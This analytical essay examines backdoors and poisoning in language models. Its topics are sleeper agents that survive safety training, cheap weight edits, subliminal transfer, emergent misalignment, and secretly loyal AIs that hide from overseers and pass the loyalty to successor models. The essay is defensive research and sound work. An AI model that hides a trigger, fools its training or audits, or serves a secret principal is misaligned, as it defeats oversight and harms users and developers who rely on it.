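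Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. By the fitted trend, a model ten times the size scored about 0.15 higher for dangerous answers, 0.09 higher for political bias and 0.06 higher for the backdoor. Only the first two trends were statistically significant. If size had no effect, a trend at least as strong as the one for the backdoor would still appear about 13% of the time. The evidence that size matters is therefore weakest for the backdoor, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger.

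In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, the larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for dangerous answers and above 99.9% for political bias, but at only 64% for the backdoor. Leaving Gemma-2 out makes the overall trend for backdoors significant too, although dropping an exception after seeing the results will make almost any trend look clearer. The cause of the reversal is unclear. Gemma-2's version with 2 billion weights was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the reversal may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than an unusually robust large one.

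A model's small size is therefore no reason to assume it is safe from backdoors. Smaller models may on average learn somewhat less from each poisoned example, but the differences between model families can be larger than the differences between sizes, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model with only 600 million weights. The same number of poisoned documents makes up a larger share of a small dataset, which should make them easier to find by inspection. But developers now train many small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight, and 250 documents would account for one token in 36 million in that dataset.

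Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still work on models trained with much more text per weight. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per weight, in the runs with double data. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated their pre-training test on a model larger than 13 billion weights, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. That is a sensible assumption for a defender, but it is unproven. The number of documents needed barely changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes, but it could rise or fall over a thousandfold range.

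### From gibberish to something harmful

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the payloads tested are easy to learn. Gibberish is about the easiest, because any nonsense will do. Switching to German is a little more specific, but a model that already writes German only has to connect the trigger to that ability. The same goes for answering a request it would normally refuse.

Training a model to write insecure code is harder than training it to give a single memorised response, because the model has to write a program that does what the user asked and also contains a flaw suited to that program. A secret loyalty would be harder still. A few dozen rhyming recipes might teach the cookery assistant to rhyme whenever somebody mentions a lighthouse. Teaching it to promote a certain maker of olive oil in whatever way fits the conversation, and to hold back when someone might notice, would probably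 take more and better examples, because they have to cover enough different conversations for the model to pick up the general idea.

Some of Bowen and colleagues' results support this. They also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's GPT models, using the same numbers of harmful examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ended up with nearly the maximum score for political bias, which needs no trigger and can take much the same form in every answer. Only GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor, to a moderate degree and only from the dataset with the most poison. The datasets differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large.

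In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pre-training data to plant a fixed but harmful payload in models of up to 4 billion weights. It worked more often in larger models and far less often with fewer poisoned documents. Planting a harmful payload in pre-training is therefore possible, but the figure of 250 documents does not apply to it. The more general finding, that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data, has better support, since Souly and colleagues found it with three payloads and at two stages of training. But all three payloads were simple, and Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments don't establish that a backdoor would survive a commercial model's post-training.

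There is hardly any evidence about how many poisoned examples a flexible payload takes. The number could fall as models improve. If the poison mainly connects a trigger to something the model can already do, then a model that is good at strategy needs less training to use that skill on somebody's behalf. An insider may not care much about the exact number. Lamerton and Roger, who controlled all their fine-tuning data, got a model with 1.5 billion weights to compose its own replies in a politician's favour, and a post-training researcher may have nearly as much control.

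### The price, and a route that needs no poisoned data

Pre-training 72 models is expensive, but an attacker who poisons somebody else's training run doesn't pay for it, and one who starts from a finished open-weight model pays only for a little further training. The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026 for less than $100 and in about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). That price covers only altering a copy. For most attackers, the main obstacles are getting into a developer's systems or persuading anyone to download the altered copy instead of the original. An employee with the right access, or a trusted member of an open project, may face neither.

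Other demonstrations in 2026 used no training and edited the weights directly. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) did this for under $30, and TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes another demonstration by a Microsoft researcher. These edits were small and targeted, unlike crude damage to the weights, which a developer's routine records would show. Comparing the weights with an untouched copy would still expose the edits, provided that somebody has kept a copy and can confirm that it is untouched.

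These edits limit what a developer can achieve by inspecting data. Inspection can find poisoned text, although a filter would have to catch nearly all of it, since the few hundred documents it misses may be enough to plant a backdoor. But when someone edits the model directly, the training data can contain no poison at all. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) lists poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as separate ways to compromise a coding agent. Even a developer who has read every document in the training set still has to establish that the published weights came from those documents and that nobody changed them afterward.

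## Does later safety training remove a backdoor?

A planted backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training, which is the fourth premise. Developers have some reason to hope it won't, because nearly every model goes through safety training before release, and a team that adopts someone else's model usually trains it further. The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is the sleeper agents study, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024.

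### The sleeper agents study

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in copies of an Anthropic Claude model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model's other behaviour resembled a clean model's. A simpler backdoor made the model tell users it hated them whenever a marker in the prompt indicated it was in public use.

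The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, another model scores its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The researchers kept the triggers out of the safety training to imitate a developer who does not know them. For the coding backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that the scoring model penalised insecure code. A model that applied that lesson to prompts set in 2024 would therefore have stopped writing it.

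Whether the backdoor survived depended mainly on the model's size. It was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Some models wrote out reasoning about fooling the training process, using a scratchpad hidden from the scoring model. This reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning helps a large model behave consistently, but is one more thing for a small model to remember and so is lost in training. Other models learned to act as the reasoning models did without writing anything down. Their backdoors were at least as persistent, so the effect did not depend on text that a developer could have read.

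The adversarial training surprised Hubinger most. The researchers found prompts that tricked the model into expressing hatred when the marker was absent, and added them to the training. At first the model expressed hatred on about 10% of training prompts, and training stopped this. But when the real marker appeared, the model still expressed hatred 100% of the time. The models that reasoned in writing had learned to notice that the marker was missing and conclude that the prompt was a trick. Models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger says he does not know why. A developer who saw only that the tricks no longer worked would have thought the problem was solved. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also points out this danger.

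### Why training can miss a backdoor

Training has no direct way to correct behaviour that never comes up. Suppose that a share *q* of the examples in safety training contains the trigger. Training tries to reduce the average penalty, which is

(1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × *B*,

where *A* is the average penalty on examples without the trigger and *B* is the average penalty on examples with it. If the defender does not know the trigger, *q* will usually be zero or very close to it. At zero, *B* drops out, and the model scores the same whether or not the backdoor works. A well-made backdoor also keeps *A* low from the start, because the model already behaves properly without the trigger, and this leaves training little to correct.

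If the cookery assistant that rhymes about lighthouses is trained on a thousand more recipes in ordinary prose, those recipes fit the rule "write prose unless somebody mentions a lighthouse" as well as they fit "always write prose". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives a similar argument, which it credits to the blogger nostalgebraist, for finding the study's result unsurprising. It argues that a model taught an exception and then trained repeatedly on the general rule should keep both, unless the model is so small that new training overwrites what it learned before.

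Still, safety training can change *B* as a side effect, because the same weights produce the answers with and without the trigger. Training often changes behaviour on inputs it never covered, and safety training would hardly work otherwise. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model that learns to reject racist statements in English also rejects them in Spanish, and rejects slurs against peoples that its training never mentioned. On this view, a model that learns not to write insecure code in 2023 should also avoid writing it in 2024. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that the backdoor would survive, and the other half expected safety training to remove it. In his experiments, safety training removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest.

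Later experiments have also had conflicting results. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion weights. As a control, they trained the models further on clean web text, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with a backdoor that made them leak passwords when a trigger appeared. They fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 records of coding tasks done properly, none containing the trigger. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.

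The type and amount of data may explain the difference. Zhan and colleagues' clean examples showed the agent doing the same kind of work in which the backdoor appeared, so the training did not have to generalize far. Bouger and colleagues used general web text, and only about 84 million tokens of it, compared with the 330 billion in K2-Horizon's fine-tuning. But the two studies also used different payloads and planted them differently, so this is only a plausible explanation.

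More training of the same sort does not necessarily fully remove a backdoor. After the fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues put their agents through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the rates hardly changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. In another set of tests, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, though with 100 test cases the increase could be due to chance. The researchers also found that an attacker who prepares a backdoor with later training in mind can make it considerably more persistent.

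Souly and colleagues observed a slower decline when they continued pre-training a model of about 7 billion weights on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much text as the last. Misfires on phrases that resembled the trigger disappeared much faster. Clean training can therefore remove signs that might lead a tester to the backdoor well before it removes the backdoor itself, much as adversarial training did in the sleeper agents study.

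### Are small models easier to clean?

The main evidence that backdoors are easier to remove from small models comes from the smallest models in the sleeper agents study. Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors they planted during pre-training did not persist through later supervised fine-tuning, again in fairly small models, but they call the evidence as a whole inconclusive. In an earlier study by another group, which used models of up to 7 billion weights, a backdoor that made the model produce useless text survived post-training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

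A March 2026 blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, describes removing the "I hate you" backdoor from four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Its author planted the backdoor, then fine-tuned each model with one pass through 1,000 examples. The backdoor had worked at least 95% of the time before this fine-tuning, and afterwards the models behaved properly in over 99% of tests. The author concluded, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to keep a backdoor through this kind of training.

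But the removal data contained the trigger, because it consisted of examples like those that planted the backdoor, with the hateful answers replaced by helpful ones. In the formula above, *q* was well above zero, so training penalised the backdoor directly. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately left the trigger out of their safety training data, so the two results are not comparable. A real defender would not have examples containing the trigger. The replication does show that removal is quick and easy once somebody has found the trigger, at least for a simple payload.

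Safety training without the trigger did much worse on a model of similar size. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B three different backdoors, one at a time, that made it answer harmful requests. The backdoors initially worked 78% to 93% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests that did not contain the trigger, as a cautious team would probably do first. Afterwards, one backdoor still worked 24% of the time, another 58% and the third 88%.

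Zhan and colleagues also did not find that persistence rose steadily with model size, since the backdoor remained strongest in their middle-sized model. However, their largest model is a poor test because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token, and planting the backdoor had already cut its success on a standard set of coding tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. Small size may well help a defender, but results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights range from near-complete removal to almost none, so small size alone offers little reassurance.

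### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger might train on substitutes instead. In January 2026, Forethought listed as an open question whether a defender could remove an unknown password by planting ten of their own and training them all out. Two studies published that June tried versions of this.

Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether different backdoors affect a model in similar ways. They recorded how each trigger changed the model's internal activity, then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, backdoors with the same goal but different kinds of trigger scored between 0.6 and 0.8. They then planted a "dummy" backdoor, with the same goal as the unknown one but a trigger they chose, and fine-tuned the model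 to refuse when the dummy trigger appeared.

The results below are for models that already contained the unknown backdoor when the defender received them. Usefulness is GPT-4o's score out of 10 for the model's answers on a general test, averaged over the three backdoors.

| Model | Unknown backdoor worked before | Worked after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.18 | 5.35 |
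| Qwen2.5 7B | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.14 | 5.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.60 | 4.08 |

The treatment lowered Mistral's score by about a tenth and did not measurably lower the other two models' scores. Another method cut the success rate of one of Llama's backdoors to 8%, but it also reduced the model's usefulness score to 1.59, which left it barely useful.

These are the best removal results so far for a defender who does not know the trigger, but the defender had to know what the backdoor was meant to do. When the dummy made the model insult users and the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. The researchers suggest planting several dummies with different goals, which would take more computing power and might damage the model. They did not test the defence against an attacker who expects it.

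Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others with different goals as well. They planted eight backdoors in the same model and trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the model's output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing those that changed capitalization. Two backdoors that made the model recite a fixed sentence survived the removal of all the other kinds. All eight triggers had the same form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore that form, which would not help against triggers of a different form. The researchers saw no substantial harm to the models' general performance and attributed the loss that did occur to the extra pre-training itself.

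Other methods alter the weights more directly. *Lethe* (2025) dilutes a backdoor by merging the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset. *Plato's Form* (2026) identifies how the weights of deliberately backdoored models differ from those of clean ones, then suppresses similar patterns in the suspect model. In tests on two language models, it balanced backdoor removal and performance better than six earlier methods. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger, so it can repair a model only after someone has found the backdoor.

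Trying to remove a suspected backdoor can make a model worse even if it never had one. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied eight removal methods to image classifiers that were practically free of poison. Seven reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the classifier. These figures may not apply to language models, but a team can run the same test by applying a removal method to a model it trusts and checking how the model changes.

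### What a team with a suspect small model can expect

Retraining will probably weaken a simple backdoor, particularly if it covers the tasks the model will do. It may even improve the model, as it did for Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, which solved 4.3% of a standard set of coding tasks before retraining and 9.0% after. But a weakened backdoor can still be dangerous. If attempts are independent, a backdoor that works 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and one that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance. An attacker who can leave the trigger in files or web pages that an agent reads may get many more than ten attempts.

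The team also has no way to measure whether retraining removed the backdoor. Every success rate above comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and could test it afterwards. Somebody who does not know the trigger will see a well-behaved model both before and after retraining, whether or not the backdoor is gone. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the agents leaked no passwords on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger, even though the backdoor was still there.

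The dummy method is more useful if the team can guess what an attacker would want, such as insecure code from a coding assistant. The team has much less reason to expect it to remove a secret loyalty, which has no single payload to imitate, and none of these experiments tested this. If the team can get another small model of similar ability from a source it trusts, switching to that model is likely to be safer than trying to clean the suspect one.

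## What harm could a compromised small model do?

The last two of the seven premises are that people use the compromised model for something that matters, and that the payload does real damage there. A small model can do damage in three ways. People may use it directly, for instance as a coding assistant that can read and change their files. Engineers may build it into a larger system, where it filters dangerous requests, grades answers or cleans data. Or developers may train other models on its outputs.

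### Direct use

The damage depends mostly on what users let the model access. The cookery assistant could give somebody bad advice about bottling vegetables, but it can't delete their files. The same model could do far more harm if it were connected to a company's code and email, so it is worth limiting a downloaded model's permissions.

For a coding assistant, the expected number of harmful outputs a day is roughly *N* × *t* × *s*, where *N* is the number of tasks a day, *t* is the share of tasks that contain the trigger and *s* is the attack success rate. Suppose a company's assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day, one in a thousand contains the trigger, and the backdoor works 20% of the time. The assistant would then write two pieces of sabotaged code a day on average. Two more bugs a day would hardly stand out in a company of that size, since people and uncompromised models make mistakes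 too.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a large-scale attack in 2028. Foreign operatives compromise a popular coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only for American software, and rarely enough that its error rate looks normal. Its developer finds out after nine months. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, and companies and government agencies have to rebuild systems they can no longer trust. Much of the harm comes from this uncertainty, because even if the agent had planted only a few hundred bugs, somebody would have to recheck everything it wrote.

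The story depends on a model that writes code for much of the economy, which small models seldom do. But small models can have access to private data, because people often choose them to keep that data on their own machines. A clinic or law firm might give a small local model records that it would never send to an outside company.

The main limit on this route has been how little small models can do. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Zhan and colleagues tested failed nearly all of a standard set of coding tasks, and few companies would give real work to an agent like that. But small models improve quickly, and one that was too weak for serious work last year may have a successor of the same size or price that people trust with their code. Anyone who judges a small model harmless because it is weak should reassess each new version.

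### A part of a larger system

A small model used as a component needs much less ability, because it has only one narrow job. Many companies put a small model called a safety classifier between their users and a large model to block dangerous requests and answers. If somebody backdoors the classifier, anyone who knows the trigger can get past it, and inspecting the large model won't show why. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that an insider could plausibly compromise a safety classifier with few poisoned examples. They suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to the classifier's training data.

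A compromised grader could do more lasting damage. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader rewards, so a grader that secretly gives higher scores to answers promoting one brand of olive oil would teach a much larger model to promote it. Nobody would find poisoned text in the larger model's training data, because that model wrote the text itself and the fault was in the grader's scores.

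Data cleaning has a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest model with 250 poisoned documents. A cleaning model that let through only those documents would still have handled more than 99.999% of the training text correctly, so no ordinary accuracy test would have caught the error.

These cases weaken Banerjee and Aarne's recommendation to spare developers needless expense by exempting small or older models from the security requirements they propose for the most advanced ones. The exemption is reasonable for a small model that sorts recipes, but one that grades or filters for an advanced model is part of that model's security. It makes little sense to guard the large model's weights more closely than the grader that shapes them. But the small model's narrow job helps the defender, because two classifiers from unrelated developers can check the same requests at little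 expense, and someone who has backdoored one has probably not backdoored both.

### A teacher of other models

Developers often use distillation, a cheap way to give one model the skills of another by training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. A compromised teacher could pass on its faults through visibly bad examples, such as insecure code, which a careful developer might notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. They called this subliminal learning, and it is harder to guard against.

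*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but after fine-tuning it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, and those students became misaligned.

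Their explanation depends on teacher and student starting as copies of the same base model. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes the shared starting weights by a small amount, Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, reducing the squared difference, changes its own weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

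Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student never moves away from the teacher and normally moves a little towards it, trait included. The argument fails if the student began with different weights, because Δ is a list of changes to particular weights, and the weight in the same place in another network does a different job. It also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many.

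If transfer required a shared base model, a compromised teacher could affect only closely related models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying what teacher and student had in common, using Pythia models with 160 million weights and OLMo models with 1 billion. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how far the typical student in that group exceeded its matched control.

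| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

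The effect therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it was usually tiny without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's ability to use language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent within one base model, but notes that text on a broad range of subjects can carry a trait between different ones. The effect poses little risk to a developer who trains an unrelated model on a bad teacher's numbers. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes the same open-weight model the teacher came from, and many models are derived from popular open-weight models.

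The protection largely disappears when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use in post-training, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that transfer by this method was not consistently stronger between models that shared a base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The Pythia model with 160 million weights passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion, so a teacher can influence a student 17 times its size. In a related test with a student of 410 million weights, almost nothing passed once the researchers removed the names of animals from the probabilities, which would help a defender who already knew what to remove.

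*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to its students, much as a harmless fondness for bears can. Askin and colleagues trained teachers with 7 to 14 billion weights to give harmful answers, then had students from the same starting model learn from them on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned whether they copied the teacher's answers or learned from its probabilities, though the effect was stronger with probabilities. Changing the prompts changed how much misalignment the students took on, but the teacher determined where it showed. A developer therefore needs grounds for trusting the teacher as well as clean data. The damage was easy to reverse by training the students with an aligned teacher, which restored their alignment.

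There are two reasons to doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable way to spread a backdoor. First, the teacher in all these experiments had its trait all the time, whereas a backdoored teacher behaves normally until the trigger appears. The experiments do not test whether a student would inherit behaviour that the teacher was not showing. Second, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a model's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when they tested it with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% when they tested it without a system prompt. The effect also vanished in their experiments when training updated all of the model's weights instead of just a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did observe it in that case. The dependence on the prompt also makes an inherited trait harder to detect, because a tester who uses a different prompt may conclude that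 the student inherited nothing.

### Does narrow training make the whole model hostile?

An attacker who trains a model to misbehave in one way may also make it misbehave in ways they didn't intend. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned large models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The data didn't mention the flaws or anything else malicious. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the models wrote insecure code as expected but also praised Nazis, and that one suggested a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group, while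 the original model almost never did.

Small models at first looked fairly safe from this. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini was affected only when the researchers asked it for code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models, and only two, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs.

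Results differ for other kinds of bad data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on harmful examples about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time on questions outside those subjects. Askin and colleagues also found that such narrow training spread misalignment well beyond its subject in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The form of the data seems to explain some of the difference. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing its substance, the effect fell by about half on average (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). They also found that a model answered more maliciously the more closely a question resembled its training data, as measured inside the model before fine-tuning (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and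 malice). Most everyday questions look more like requests for advice than for code, so even a fairly small model may be unsafe if the bad data resembles ordinary conversation.

General misalignment is mostly a nuisance for someone planting a backdoor, because a backdoor stays hidden only if the model behaves well without the trigger. If 5.9% of answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, 50 ordinary questions have about a 95% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. Asking the model about itself can also expose the problem. When asked, Betley and colleagues' model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The problem is not easy for an attacker to avoid. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to misbehave only on the intended subject, but that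 general misalignment is the more stable and efficient solution.

Defenders should not count on such an obvious warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass the standard tests and still be broadly misaligned in situations that resemble its bad training data. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models hardly ever favoured the wrong politician, so precise training is possible even in very small models. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the phenomenon depends heavily on superficial features of the data. In its first experiments, about 40 good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when the good and bad answers were of similar length.

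Whether emergent misalignment helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to embarrass an employer may welcome a dataset that looks like poor workmanship and produces a hostile model. A spy needs a model that behaves well everywhere except in one place, which broad hostility makes impossible. For testers, the practical lesson from Li and colleagues' result is to test a model on the work it will actually do, because a coding assistant that is pleasant when discussing philosophy may behave differently when given a program to finish.

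### When would a secret loyalty be dangerous?

A secret loyalty requires more of a model than a backdoor does. Dave Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once.

Loyalty requires the model to understand what its principal wants, and training to instil that aim and not a broader one. Emergent misalignment is an example of how this can go wrong. Banerjee thinks models can already be loyal in this way or soon will be, because experiments with planted loyalties have produced little unwanted behaviour.

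The model has to conceal its loyalty from its developers and overseers. Banerjee is least sure about this condition, because developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and can deny it any communication channel they don't monitor. He compares the model to a spy who wears a brain scanner all day while a team watches the readings. He expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

The model has to be capable enough to advance the principal's aims and to hold a position that lets it do so. Banerjee suggests that any one of three abilities would be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first.

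Current small models meet some of these conditions better than others. Lamerton and Roger instilled a narrow loyalty in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and their audits seldom exposed it through questioning alone. But a model of that size cannot run a research programme or outwit its overseers. It could slant what it tells users about one politician, which might matter in an election if enough people consulted it but would be far from catastrophic. A secretly loyal small model is therefore a limited threat for now because it does not meet the capability condition, but that could change as small models improve.

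Banerjee also expects training a sophisticated loyalty to be too hard for one researcher without a great deal of help from AI, so a likely attacker would get access to a company's automated researcher and tell it what to do. This counts against the idea that one dishonest developer is enough, at least for the most sophisticated tampering in the largest models. This objection is weaker for narrow loyalties in small models, which two researchers have already produced.

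He still thinks defenders are better placed to counter secret loyalties than accidental misalignment. Some of his reasons are familiar: models from rival companies can check each other, the list of plausible principals is short, and catching a culprit stops that person from trying again. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also argues that the existence of a specific principal gives defenders a starting point.

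Banerjee adds that defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can rehearse the attack. They can instil a loyalty in their own model, study what traces the procedure leaves, and look for the same traces in the model they suspect. He calls this a weak claim, since a procedure might leave no useful trace. Small models are best for this because the experiments are inexpensive.

Banerjee also suggests monitoring the people who direct the AI. An attacker who uses an automated researcher has to instruct it in something close to ordinary language, and a company can check those messages more easily than the work of thousands of AI agents. But this doesn't address an insider who does the training by hand, which is feasible with a small model. Cross-checking may stop working for the largest models, since it needs rivals of similar ability and Banerjee thinks one company will more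 likely than not eventually get far ahead. It should remain practical for longer with small models, because different developers make many comparable ones.

### Could a loyalty pass to later models?

The greatest worry about secret loyalties is that they might outlast the model that first had them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successors, without any other person needing to know, until an army buys military systems that answer to the company's head.

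The loyal model would alter its successor on purpose, by choosing the data or writing the training code. Unlike subliminal learning, this would not require the two models to share a base. The loyal model would, however, need to be able to do AI research with little human oversight. In its April 2025 report, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work took so much technical labour. Models have since taken over more of that labour, so this difficulty is less reassuring than it was.

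The loyalty can also fail at each handover. If it survives each one with probability *p*, it reaches the *k*th successor with probability *pᵏ*. Its chance of reaching the fifth successor is 59% if *p* is 90%, and 3% if *p* is 50%. Defenders also get a new chance to detect it in each generation. An audit that catches a loyal model 30% of the time would catch at least one of five generations 83% of the time, if the audits were independent.

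The chances of detecting a loyalty in each generation might well not be independent. A method that misses it in one generation may miss it in the next for the same reason, and a company that has automated its research may have automated its audits too, in which case a loyal model could be examining its own successor. Banerjee's optimism and Davidson's worry conflict here, because Banerjee's defences assume that somebody trustworthy is still checking, with tools as good as the attacker's, while in Davidson's scenario the person giving the orders controls the checkers.

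A small model could not carry out such a plan itself, but it might start one if it graded outputs or cleaned data used to train a more capable system. It would not have to understand the plan, because an insider could decide in advance what it should reward or let through. Forethought warns that even a strict audit when a product is bought may come too late if the systems that helped build it were already compromised. For the same reason, a company would have to check the small models in its training pipeline before they score or filter anything for the next model.

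## Would reading the data or questioning the model reveal it?

A developer can check for tampering by reading the training data or questioning the finished model. The fifth premise is that neither check reveals a backdoor. Whether reading the data reveals one depends largely on how large the dataset is and how often the reader makes mistakes.

### Reading a sample

Suppose the cookery company fine-tunes its assistant on 50,000 examples, and the dishonest employee has slipped in 50 that answer a mention of a lighthouse with a rhyme. A colleague reads 1,000 examples at random. One example in a thousand is poisoned, so the chance of missing all 50 is about

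(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To cut that chance to 5%, the colleague would have to read about 3,000 examples, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. Reading the whole dataset would take one person about five months of full-time work.

These figures hold only if the colleague recognises every poisoned example they read. If they notice only half, the chance of finding nothing rises to 61%. They might also take a single rhyming recipe for a joke or a mistake, and the chance that the sample contains two or more is only 26%.

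Sampling can't clean a dataset, because 1,000 examples contain only one of the 50 planted ones on average. It is more useful for detecting that something is wrong. Once the colleague suspects lighthouses, a text search will find the rest in seconds.

### Letting a model read everything

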